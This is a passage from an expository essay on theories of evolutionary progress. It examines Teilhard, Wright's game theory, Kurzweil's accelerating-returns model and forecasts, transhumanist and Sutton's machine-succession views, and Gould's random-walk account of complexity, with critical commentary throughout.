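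The end of this process is the Omega Point, a supreme consciousness in which human minds unite. Teilhard argued that each would remain a person within the whole rather than dissolve into it, because love joins people at the centre of what they are. (Ray Kurzweil's later forecast of minds merging with machines has a similar outline.) Teilhard also insisted that Omega already exists and acts on minds now. Souls, he wrote, break away from the Earth one by one and carry their consciousness up to it. This gave him an answer to the dissolution that awaited Spencer's perfect society, since what mattered would have left the Earth before it died.

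### Where the evidence stops

Several of Teilhard's starting points are sound. Brains have become much larger in some lineages, humans are one species on a finite globe, and they communicate far more than they used to.

Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness goes well beyond these facts. It treats the brain as the measure of evolution's direction, which favours humans even more openly than Huxley's criteria do. Plants are complex and successful but have no brains, and Teilhard could say only that their inner life was too diffuse to follow. Radial energy adds no evidence, because the only sign that it has grown is the increase in complexity it is supposed to explain.

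The forecast depends on analogy. In *The Atomism of Spirit* (1941), Teilhard compared the multitude of human beings to the multitude of atoms, and expected consciousness to advance through union as matter had. *Man's Place in Nature* (1966), another of his posthumous books, projects recurring past patterns toward the same destination. However, most atoms have never become part of a cell, and most living things are still single cells. When small units combine, they sometimes form something more complex, but it doesn't follow that the members of any particular species will combine, still less that they will form one mind.

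Teilhard brings in his faith openly at the end of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In the 1959 Harper edition, the chapters on Omega come before the epilogue, "The Christian Phenomenon", as if he had reached Omega through science alone and then recognised it through religion. *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an essay on his thought, explains that he identified the Omega of evolution with the Christ of Revelation. It quotes him in 1946 as saying that Christ's cosmic attributes reach their full dimension only if evolution is spiritual and convergent.

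But the earlier chapters need faith as well. No one could infer from fossils and population growth that there is a centre that loves people and receives their souls. Teilhard also used a hope as a premise when he held that the best guarantee that something will happen is that it seems vitally necessary to us.

### Huxley's introduction, Medawar's review and Simpson's objection

The English edition was an immediate success. Several critics named it book of the year, and one suggested it might be the book of the century, Towers reported in *Teilhard de Chardin*. Huxley helped by writing an introduction in which he called Teilhard's speculation bold but "disciplined by logic" and said that the two of them had been on the same quest since their twenties.

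Huxley also had reservations about Teilhard's argument. He would have called complexity a precondition of mind, not its cause. He thought Teilhard had left it unclear whether the noosphere meant thinking people or the systems of thought in which they live. He noted that Teilhard said little about the value of cultural variety, although Teilhard knew that convergence could end in drab uniformity. He could not accept the attempt to reconcile evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

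Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize the year before, reviewed *The Phenomenon of Man* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961. He called most of it nonsense and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". He thought the book had succeeded because many people had been educated beyond their capacity for analytical thought. Huxley had expressed reservations about Teilhard's attempt to reconcile Christianity with evolution, and Medawar replied that this reconciliation was what the book was about.

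Along with the abuse, Medawar raised serious objections. He complained that Teilhard used words such as "energy", "tension" and "dimension" as metaphors but relied on the authority they have in physics. The book describes consciousness sometimes as a form of energy, sometimes as a dimension, and sometimes as made of particles. Teilhard wrote that complexity increases in geometrical progression, though he had no quantity that could be multiplied. He also called the first cells "infinitely complex", which leaves no room for later evolution to make life more complex. Medawar also observed that Teilhard could find a trend toward larger brains in every lineage only by excluding those in which it doesn't occur.

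Medawar then tried to say what Teilhard might have meant. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, so radial energy could perhaps stand for information in the engineer's sense. He also suggested that genetic material might spontaneously produce variants more elaborate than circumstances require. If so, evolution would have the kind of upward bias that progressivists need. But that bias would be a fact about chemistry, and Medawar saw no reason to call it consciousness. This is the most useful part of the review, because it shows that someone could accept a driven trend toward complexity and still reject everything Teilhard built on it.

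The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson was friendlier to Teilhard but no more persuaded by his argument. In *With Sir Julian's Blessing*, published in The Freethinker in January 1961, Colin McCall quoted Simpson's 1960 review, which considered Teilhard "primarily a Christian mystic" and only secondarily, although importantly, a scientist. The order matters because a mystic who already knows where evolution leads will notice the fossils that point there, and is less likely to be surprised than a scientist who starts from the fossils. Simpson later classed theories of directed evolution like Teilhard's as theology.

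The philosopher Michael Polanyi liked many passages in the book but had a related worry about its vagueness. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he remarked that people with diametrically opposed views could read it with equal enthusiasm. Huxley, who rejected the supernatural, and Teilhard's Catholic admirers are an example.

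Teilhard had defenders, among them the theologian Charles Raven. *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer*, a review of Raven's book on him, suggests that Medawar had offended Raven by refusing to take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously. A better reply to Medawar starts with consciousness, which even a complete description of the outside of things seems to leave out. If minds evolved gradually from matter, then either consciousness appeared where there had been none, or something like it was present from the beginning. Both options are hard to accept, though philosophers still defend the second under the name of panpsychism. Medawar quoted Teilhard's version of this argument and mocked it, but he didn't explain where consciousness came from.

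I don't think this reply can rescue the law, however, even if it rescues the "within".

Panpsychism is a view about what matter is like, and it is compatible with any history of life, including one that never got beyond bacteria. Even if every molecule has some faint inner life, that life might intensify in some lineages and fade in others, as it presumably would have when the tapeworm's ancestors became simpler.

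### Steering or convergence

Huxley and Teilhard disagreed about whether evolution has a final end, though they agreed on so much else that Huxley's introduction can make their views seem to differ only in vocabulary. Teilhard held that the end, which he called Omega, already exists and that evolution converges on it. Huxley thought that blind selection had produced a species that can choose, and that what happens next depends on its choices. In a footnote, he supposed that Teilhard meant Omega as a truly final condition, and suggested that it might have been better to think of it as a new state of organisation whose sequel nobody can yet imagine.

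They therefore drew opposite lessons from humanity's special position. Huxley thought no other species could take over from humans, and concluded that progress was in danger and that people had to plan for it. Teilhard placed humanity at the head of evolution's main axis, and thought that the need for it to succeed was a reason to expect that it would. He wanted people to work for that success through organised research and closer union, and he accepted that some might refuse. But he thought those who did the work were cooperating with a movement that had begun long before them and would not fail in the end.

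A war that killed everyone would be a disaster on either view. On Huxley's view, it would end progress on Earth, probably for good, but it wouldn't contradict his account of past evolution. On Teilhard's view, it would also mean that he had been wrong about where evolution was going.

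## Ray Kurzweil and Robert Wright: progress through culture and technology

Robert Wright, an American journalist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, each published a theory of progress around 2000. Both argued that a single process runs through biology, culture and technology, whereas Huxley had thought that progress came first from blind selection and then from human choice. Wright attributed this process to the rewards of cooperation, and Kurzweil to the way each stage of evolution helps the next.

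Wright was openly sympathetic to the religious side of the tradition. His introduction, which Kurzweil republished on his website as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), opens with a quotation from Teilhard, and in Metanexus' *Nonzero* he described his book as "an exercise in natural theology". But he rejected Teilhard's idea of radial energy. Torenberg's *does evolution have a direction* quotes him as holding that natural selection is "the only engine of evolution", even if a larger purpose might be working through it.

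### Wright and the gains from cooperation

Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) borrows its main idea from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, whatever one player wins, the others lose. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose. Wright thought life is full of non-zero-sum games, and that organisms and societies have become more complex because complexity helps them gain from such games.

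In an invented example, two households live by catching rabbits, and each catches three a day on its own. With a long net that takes both households to hold, they catch ten a day and share them equally. Holding the net is tiring, though, and a household that slacks off can still demand a share. The table gives one household's daily result in rabbits, after allowing for its effort.

| | The other household works | The other household shirks |
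|---|---|---|
| **This household works** | 5 | 1 |
| **This household shirks** | 6 | 3 |

Each household gets more by shirking whatever the other does, so both shirk and each ends up with three rabbits when it could have had five. If they appoint a hunt leader who fines any shirker three rabbits, a shirker gets three rabbits instead of six when the other household works, and none instead of three when it shirks. Working is then the better choice in both cases. Each household can give the leader half a rabbit and still have four and a half. Their society now has a new role, so it is more complex if complexity is measured by the number of different parts, and its members eat better.

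Wright saw this happen repeatedly as villages joined into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states, with writing, money and better transport letting people deal with strangers further away. He gave the same explanation for living things, in which genes cooperate within a cell and cells within a body. A cancer cell is one that doesn't cooperate and that the body has failed to stop. Rivalry also encourages cooperation, according to the notes to his interview on The Christian Transhumanist Podcast, because groups in a zero-sum contest with outsiders have more reason to cooperate among themselves. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, Wright traced the pattern across almost four billion years and expected it to lead to cooperation on a planetary scale. He did not think this strictly inevitable, preferring the phrase "so probable as to inspire wonder", which Rule (2008)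 quotes in *Game theory and human destiny*.

This mechanism is better than Spencer's because it explains why more complex arrangements might outcompete simpler ones without requiring anyone to inherit acquired habits. But it works only when the gain from cooperating exceeds the resources needed to organise it. If the net caught seven rabbits instead of ten, the households would have three each after giving their leader his share, exactly what they had without him. For most living things, joining up has apparently never been worthwhile, since most are still single cells. Wright argued against Gould that selection has nevertheless pushed complexity upward in biology, and settling that dispute depends on the fossil record.

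The example also shows that a gain from cooperation need not go to the cooperators. The net brings in four extra rabbits a day, and the leader could keep nearly all of them while leaving both households better off than if they left. If he can stop them from leaving, he can take even more. Many early states did roughly this to their peasants and slaves, and these states were larger and more complex than the societies they absorbed.

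Wright hoped that growing interdependence would improve people's morals as well as their incomes, because people have a reason to care about anyone whose fortunes are tied to their own. In a 2006 talk, *Progress is not a zero-sum game*, he presented these linked fortunes as a means of saving humanity. According to Publishers Weekly's *Nonzero the Logic of Human Destiny*, he expected a world in which greed and hatred had outlived their usefulness. That may well happen in places, but people who give up hatred because it no longer benefits them have a reason to take it up again when it does. Self-interest also gives them no reason to care about anyone who has nothing to trade.

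### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) made a larger claim than Wright's. He argued that every evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, that technology is such a process, and that within decades it would produce a "Singularity", a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

Kurzweil began by arguing that evolution involves feedback, because it uses the products of one stage to make the next, so better products make the process faster. His biological examples are DNA, which gave life a reliable record of what had worked, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian period, which let organs such as the brain evolve quickly afterwards. In technology, engineers drew the first computers on paper and then used those computers to design better ones. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful.

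Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, described how each technological method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, and then hardly at all. Overall improvement continues because new methods replace old ones. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum. Transistors, which were already selling in portable radios, then took over. Kurzweil counted five methods in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

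Kurzweil knew the standard objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. He replied that an evolutionary process runs on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is close to running out. This reply is incomplete, because computing also needs factories, electricity and money, which are limited. His confidence that a new method will always turn up also rests on only four past cases in one industry.

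His third step treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, new body plans in the Cambrian took tens of millions, humanlike animals took millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil thought the pace then became too fast for evolution through DNA, and technology took over. Stone tools and fire took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided this history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a universe saturated with intelligence.

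A difference between technology and biological evolution is a problem for this argument. Before transistors replaced vacuum tubes, people had foreseen the tubes' limits and funded research on an alternative, which no animal does for its descendants. An industry may therefore have a fairly dependable way of getting from one S-curve to the next even if life never had one. Many lineages reached the top of their curve and stayed there, like *Lingula*, or died out.

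### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every ten years. If it doubles at the start of each decade, the first decade brings 10 × 2 = 20 years' worth of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800, but the difference doesn't matter much for this kind of argument.

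He added that this would be about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century, but this comparison restates the first finding. Anything that doubles every decade grows by a factor of 1,024 in a century, so each century must bring about a thousand times as much progress as the one before.

The main difficulty is Kurzweil's unit of progress, the "paradigm shift". Nobody knows how many paradigm shifts the printing press was worth, or whether antibiotics count for more than the telephone. By his reckoning, the first 25 years of the century should have brought a hundred years of progress at the old rate (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8). Those years have passed, but without a clear unit there is no way to check whether he was right.

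### The model and the forecast of 2023

Computing is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled about every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the end of the century. The growth rate was itself increasing, and he built a small model to explain why.

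Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Together these give

W′ = kW, and therefore W = W₀e^(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let total spending on computers grow exponentially too, as e^(at). Now

W′ = k·e^(at)·W, and therefore W = W₀·exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

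This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate, k·e^(at), itself grows exponentially. If knowledge initially grows at 10 per cent a year and spending doubles every decade, the growth rate reaches 20 per cent after ten years, 40 after twenty and 80 after thirty.

Kurzweil instead printed the solution V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. In this formula, the growth rate rises by equal steps, for example from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 per cent. He made a mistake in the algebra, but it is harmless because the equations he started from do give the result he wanted.

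More importantly, Kurzweil assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W, the knowledge already accumulated. If ideas get harder to find, each addition to knowledge will take more computing than the last. If the growth rate were proportional to the square root of W instead, then with constant spending knowledge would increase only as the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, and data on twentieth-century computers supported him. But the model can't show that *every* evolutionary process accelerates, since it assumes the feedback that produces the acceleration.

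Kurzweil used the trend to forecast when computers would match the human brain's processing speed. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that make 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 to buy it around 2023. The curve he fitted to his data, a true double exponential, gives about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations a second per $1,000 for 2023 and 2.3 × 10^16 for 2024.

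The supercomputer was about two years late, since IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012. The $1,000 brain is later still. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999 and advertised about 3,350 trillion operations a second, or 1.7 × 10^15 for every $1,000. That is a twelfth of Kurzweil's figure, or perhaps a seventh after allowing for inflation since 2001. It is also the most favorable count available, because it uses four-bit numbers and assumes that the card can skip many of the zeros. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the card falls short by a factor of nearly 400. Kurzweil said that his figures from 2000 onward were for simple neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, so the favorable count is probably closer to what he meant.

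Kurzweil's forecast of computing power was off by a factor of about ten, which is respectable for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead. On his fitted curve, $1,000 bought only about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. He also expected computers to learn by reading the world's literature during the 2010s, which turned out about right. Critics who dismissed him in 2001 because exponential trends never last have a worse record than he does. But none of this helps determine whether the result is good, and forecasting computing power does not require a law that also covers biological evolution.

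### Who picks the milestones?

For the longer history, Kurzweil relied on a chart in his 2005 book that plots how long ago each event happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the time by ten.

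Critics, among them the biologist PZ Myers, have charged that Kurzweil chose the milestones that would produce the line. Kurzweil had already answered this in the book, where he combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the fifteen lists, grouped the events into 28 clusters and also found the acceleration.

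The reply rebuts the charge that the chart reflects one man's taste, but not the suspicion that everyone who makes such lists shares that taste. All of them were modern people, who know and care more about recent events. A family history might have entries from 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1 years ago. The gaps of 54, 18, 6 and 2 years would form a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart, simply because the family remembers more of its recent past. A scholar in 1700 could have drawn a similar line ending in 1700. Part of the slope is guaranteed, because an event from fifty years ago can't be followed by a gap of a thousand years. So the chart adds little to the computing data, which already show that some technologies have sped up a great deal in the last century or so.

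If evolution accelerates toward intelligence wherever it occurs, as Kurzweil's law implies, the galaxy ought to contain civilisations far older than ours. By his own figures, they would start spreading at close to the speed of light within a few centuries of inventing computers. He accepted this reasoning and concluded that there probably aren't any such civilisations, and that humans are "in the lead". He admitted that this was very unlikely on its face, but replied that if we weren't here, we wouldn't be around to notice. By that reasoning, however, our own existence is very little evidence of how strongly evolution tends toward minds.

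### From order to love

Kurzweil holds that evolution increases "order", which he defined in the 2004 essay as information that fits a purpose. He distinguished order from complexity, since a simpler solution can fit a purpose better. In the evolution of life, he wrote, "the purpose is to survive", while in a program that evolves stock market strategies, it is to make money.

This definition is clear and close to what biologists mean by adaptation. It implies that the tapeworm's ancestors gained order when they lost their gut. Order in this sense has no more to do with goodness than fitness does. Yet near the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves toward greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Because people have described God as having all these qualities without limit, he concluded that evolution "moves inexorably toward our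 conception of God". He also called evolution the purpose of life. He did not explain why a process that increases order, defined in terms of survival, would also increase love.

Kurzweil insisted that such language described where evolution was going and was not part of his evidence. He said that economic forces drove technology. His speech-recognition company found that each slightly more intelligent version of its software sold better than the one before. It could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the price, and it couldn't give away the one before that. Competitors that fell behind went out of business. He concluded that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop machines from becoming more intelligent.

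This is a good argument that intelligence will increase. It describes a bias toward increase, which would make the rise a driven trend rather than a passive one, and it has held up well since. It also gives Kurzweil some support for a claim about value, because buyers choose what they want, whereas prey don't choose to be eaten. But people also buy weapons, spyware and slot machines, and better ones sell for more. As for love, a company can sell a machine that behaves affectionately whether or not it feels anything. Kurzweil thought that no objective test could settle whether a machine is conscious. He expected people to accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines would be persuasive, and he called this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

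Kurzweil also argued from ancestry, writing in 2005 that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come from human civilisation and partly from the study of human brains. He expected them to feel reverence for their biological heritage. Looking after ordinary humans would take only a trivial part of their abilities, and the biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so they could easily leave it alone.

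The machines would probably have the resources to preserve biological life, but that doesn't tell us whether they would want to. Humans descend from fish but have little reverence for them. Kurzweil also anticipated this objection, and gave it to Molly, a character in the dialogue that ends the chapter. When she is told that the machines will preserve biological life just as people now try to save the rainforest, she answers that this is exactly what she was afraid of. Whether machines would keep human values depends on what shapes them once humans no longer control them, and having human ancestors doesn't settle that.

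Kurzweil was less optimistic about the outcome than his reputation suggests. In his 2001 essay, he warns of engineered pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons, of microscopic robots that copy themselves without limit, and of others that terrorists or governments might slip into the water supply to control people's thoughts. He supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a guideline that engineers not build things that can replicate in the wild. He took some comfort from people's success in controlling computer viruses, and argued that people would take deadlier replicators far more seriously. The comparison is a little hopeful, since people can restore a computer from a backup but not a person killed by a pathogen.

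He also wrote that the story of the century "has not yet been written", and in 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would amplify our ability to act on our destructive inclinations. These warnings seem right, but they don't fit with an inexorable movement toward infinite love. If the outcome depends on guidelines, regulators and luck, then the law of accelerating returns predicts only more power, and people have to make sure it is used well.

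### Doubts among the transhumanists

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who shared Kurzweil's hopes for technology. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, supported developing technologies to enhance human beings but made three arguments against the view that history shows progress.

The first is that technology creates new ways for humanity to destroy itself. Verdoux used Bostrom's list of 23 kinds of existential risk, meaning risks that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Before 1945 there had been only one or two. If technology improves exponentially, Verdoux argued, the dangers may grow exponentially too, toward an "existential risk singularity".

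Counting kinds of risk is a poor way to measure danger, because one likely disaster is worse than twenty remote ones, and four of the 23 are catch-all entries for unforeseen risks. Verdoux therefore also cited estimates of the total risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent over five hundred years. Bostrom put the chance of self-destruction at no less than 25 per cent over a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50 per cent chance that intelligent life would not survive this century. These are educated guesses about different periods (Leslie's works out at only about 7 per cent a century), so they don't show a trend. But they do support the weaker claim that humans may now have the means to kill everyone, which they lacked before the middle of the twentieth century, and this is enough to trouble a progressivist.

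Verdoux's second argument is that believers in progress count the problems technology solves but leave out the ones it causes. Kurzweil had suggested that police robots could guard against runaway microscopic replicators. Verdoux observed that if the robots worked, they would restore, at considerable expense, roughly the safety people had before anyone invented the replicators.

The third concerns the past. Kurzweil liked to ask who would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux called this a hasty generalisation and cited the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who thought that city-dwellers in Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. On Cohen's evidence, health declined when people took up farming some 12,000 years ago, and for most of them it did not clearly improve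 until the nineteenth or twentieth century. If that is right, technology advanced for thousands of years while ordinary lives got worse. The last century or two could still be the start of a lasting improvement, but they are a small part of the history that Kurzweil's law is meant to describe. This also counts against Wright, because farming villages and early states were the kind of larger cooperation he had in mind.

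Verdoux still thought that people should go ahead, arguing that banning whole fields of research would drive the work underground, where it would be more dangerous. Kurzweil had given the same reason. The two writers recommended much the same thing, although they disagreed about whether history is a story of progress.

The sociologist Hughes (2010) wrote in *Problems of Transhumanism* that natural selection provides no support for progress, and that humanity, like every other creature, is on "a random walk through a mine field". He thought Kurzweil's belief in unstoppable trends continued the Enlightenment's faith in inevitable improvement, which had itself adapted the Christian expectation of a kingdom of heaven on Earth. He wanted transhumanists to keep their hope but treat progress as something to work for.

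According to Hughes, many transhumanists had already lowered their expectations after the dot-com crash of 2000. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth. American technology shares kept falling for more than a year. In his 2005 book, he described the rise in share prices from 1997 to 2000 as a bubble and pointed out that internet use had grown smoothly the whole time. He was right about the growth of the internet, but in 2001 he had wrongly assumed that because a technology was spreading exponentially, its worth to shareholders must be rising too.

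In 2009 the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ rewrote its declaration of principles at Bostrom's urging. Hughes, who voted for the new text as a board member, quotes its warning that "although all progress is change, not all change is progress".

### Machine succession as the next stage

The older confidence has returned among some people as AI has improved. Effective accelerationism is an online movement that began in 2022. Two of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord, argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that life and civilisation grew out of this tendency, and that people should help it along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the vehicle of intelligence. Like Spencer's argument, theirs moves from what happens in the universe to what people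 ought to want without justifying the step. It also needs some further standard to explain why a civilisation is better than a fire that uses as much energy.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a more careful version in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, because no single authority speaks for humanity or could hold everyone back, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He placed this succession in a cosmic sequence from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and then to things that living beings design. He thought people should be proud of bringing it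 about.

Each of Sutton's four reasons could be true without the result being good, because they concern who will end up with power and not what they will do with it. He seemed to recognise this, since he said we could choose to regard the machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified. Kurzweil had treated the machines' kinship with us as a fact. If it is a choice, people would presumably want to know what the machines were like before making it.

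## Does evolution push life toward greater complexity?

Spencer, Teilhard, Wright and Kurzweil disagreed about what pushes life toward greater complexity, but they all thought something does. Gould, in *Full House* (1996), accepted that the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, but he attributed the rise to random spreading away from his wall of minimum complexity. If he was right, the rise is not evidence that anything pushed complexity up.

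### A random walk away from a wall

Gould thought that chemistry forced life to start at the wall of minimal complexity. He wrote, "You cannot begin by precipitating a lion out of the primeval soup." He compared later lineages to a drunk who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him whenever he staggers the other way.

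A small model makes the argument exact. Let X be the number of kinds of parts a lineage has above the minimum. At each step, a fair coin decides whether the lineage gains one or loses one, except that a lineage at zero has nothing to lose and stays there:

X → max(0, X ± 1).

If every lineage starts at zero, the mean after n steps is close to √(2n/π) − ½, which is about 7.5 after 100 steps and 79 after 10,000. Among a thousand lineages, the most complex would typically reach about 33 after 100 steps and 330 after 10,000. Zero is still the most common single value. The mean rises only because of the wall at zero. Lineages above zero are as likely to go down by one as up by one, but those at zero cannot go down, so each step raises the mean by half the share of lineages at zero.

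The coin need not be fair. After 10,000 steps, the model gives roughly these results:

| Chance of an upward step | Mean | Share at zero | Most complex of 1,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.5 | 18% | 34 |
| 50% | 79 | 0.8% | 330 |
| 55% | 1,000 | almost none | 1,300 |

The most complex lineage ends up far above the minimum in every row, so we can't use Julian Huxley's measure of progress, the upper level that organisms reach, to tell whether lineages are more likely to gain or lose complexity. With a 45 per cent chance of an increase, mean complexity soon stops rising, but the maximum would still climb from 34 to about 69 if the number of lineages grew from a thousand to a million. Life could therefore tend toward simplicity overall while its maximum complexity kept rising.

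Gould suspected that evolution might have a slight bias toward lower complexity, because hundreds of thousands of species are parasites and many parasites lose organs. He then partly withdrew the suggestion. As an adult, the barnacle *Sacculina* is a sac attached to a crab, but its larvae pass through several free-swimming forms before one settles on the crab, grows a dart and injects the cells that become the adult. If the whole life cycle is counted, the parasite may have become more complex than its ancestors.

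Gould's argument shows what could happen, but the fair coin is a poor model of bacteria. After 10,000 steps, fewer than one lineage in a hundred is at zero, and the values just above zero are almost as common. Bacteria dominate life far more than this distribution would predict. Either simple lineages rarely change their number of parts, or they branch more often than complex ones, or lineages are more likely to lose parts than gain them. None of these possibilities supports progressivism, but they mean the model alone can't show that life's actual history was passive.

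Whether bacteria are the most common form of life also depends on what one counts. They are easily the most numerous. Gould thought they might also rank first by weight, citing a rough estimate by the physicist Thomas Gold that the bacteria living in underground rock could outweigh everything on the surface. But a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo found that plants held about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, and bacteria about 70.

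The word "random" also misleads some readers. Natural selection could favour every step in a passive trend. The theory requires only that selection favour steps toward simplicity, such as the tapeworm's loss of its gut, about as often as steps toward complexity. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, an essay critical of Gould, instead takes him to mean that organisms merely wander into complexity and that natural selection does not produce it.

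### McShea's tests

Life began at the wall of minimum complexity, so it is hard to tell from its whole history whether evolution pushed it toward complexity or it spread at random. Smaller groups are more useful because some started well away from the wall. The first mammal did, for example, so its descendants could have become either simpler or more complex. Gould explains three tests that McShea devised for such cases.

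One way to test whether a trend toward complexity is driven or passive is to track the simplest members of the group. If something pushes every lineage toward greater complexity, these members should become more complex or at least rarer. If the trend is passive, some should stay as simple as ever. Life as a whole looks passive by this test, because bacteria still exist. But bacteria could also have stayed simple if the push acted only on other lineages, so the result is weak evidence.

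A stronger test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many descendants are more complex and how many are less. It needs a good fossil record and a sensible choice of ancestor. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject for teachers, points out that if a species began very near the minimum complexity, its descendants will probably be more complex whether the trend is passive or driven.

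The remaining test is for skew, a longer tail on one side of a distribution than on the other. Life's complexity has a long tail on the high side, which either a wall or a push could produce. McShea proposed examining subgroups far from the wall. A push should give them a long upper tail as well, whereas random spreading should leave them roughly symmetrical.

The answer may also differ with scale. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a case in which selection steadily drives each lineage, some upward and some downward, so the trend in the whole group is passive. A single trend can also have both passive and driven components. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a method for dividing an observed trend into these components and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals.

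### Size in the sea

Fossils record body size far better than complexity, so body size is a good trait for trying out the tests. The two are different, though, since a large jellyfish may have no more kinds of parts than a small one.

Gould studied species of foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, that float near the ocean surface. They diversified three times, once in the Cretaceous and again after each of two mass extinctions, and each time the largest species grew larger. Palaeontologists had treated this as the best evidence for Cope's rule, which holds that lineages tend to increase in size. Gould plotted 377 species by their size when they first appeared. Small species remained plentiful throughout, and the most common size showed no lasting increase in any of the three episodes.

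The wall in this case was the sieve that researchers use to wash the sediment, which removes anything smaller than about 150 micrometres. The minimum could hardly change, so the test of the minimum is worthless here. Gould therefore relied on a 1995 study by Anthony Arnold, D. C. Kelly and W. C. Parker, who had data on ancestors and descendants for 342 species from the last 65 million years. The differences in size between ancestors and descendants formed a symmetrical bell curve around zero. If a sieve had removed some of the smallest descendants, increases would have looked more common than they were, so the missing species can't have concealed a bias toward larger size. This is one of the clearest cases of a passive trend in palaeontology.

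David Jablonski found a similar result in clams. In 33 of the 58 late Cretaceous genera he studied, the largest later species was bigger than the largest earlier one. But in 22 of those 33, Gould reports, the smallest later species was no bigger than the smallest earlier one, so the range of sizes had widened.

Gould expected most supposed cases of Cope's rule to turn out this way, but the largest study since then contradicted him. In 2015, Noel Heim and colleagues published in *Science* the sizes of 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. Average volume had increased 150-fold. The maximum had increased more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum had fallen by less than a factor of ten. Their simulations of random drift from a small starting size did not reproduce this pattern.

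Something therefore did favour size. Heim and colleagues found that most of the increase came from classes of animals that were already large and that branched into more genera than others did, rather than from animals evolving larger bodies than their ancestors. A country's average height would rise in the same way if tall families had more children, even if no child was taller than its parents. Differences between whole groups drove the trend, which makes it very different from the inner drives proposed by orthogenesis, and it was a trend in size rather than complexity.

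### Backbones, shells and limbs

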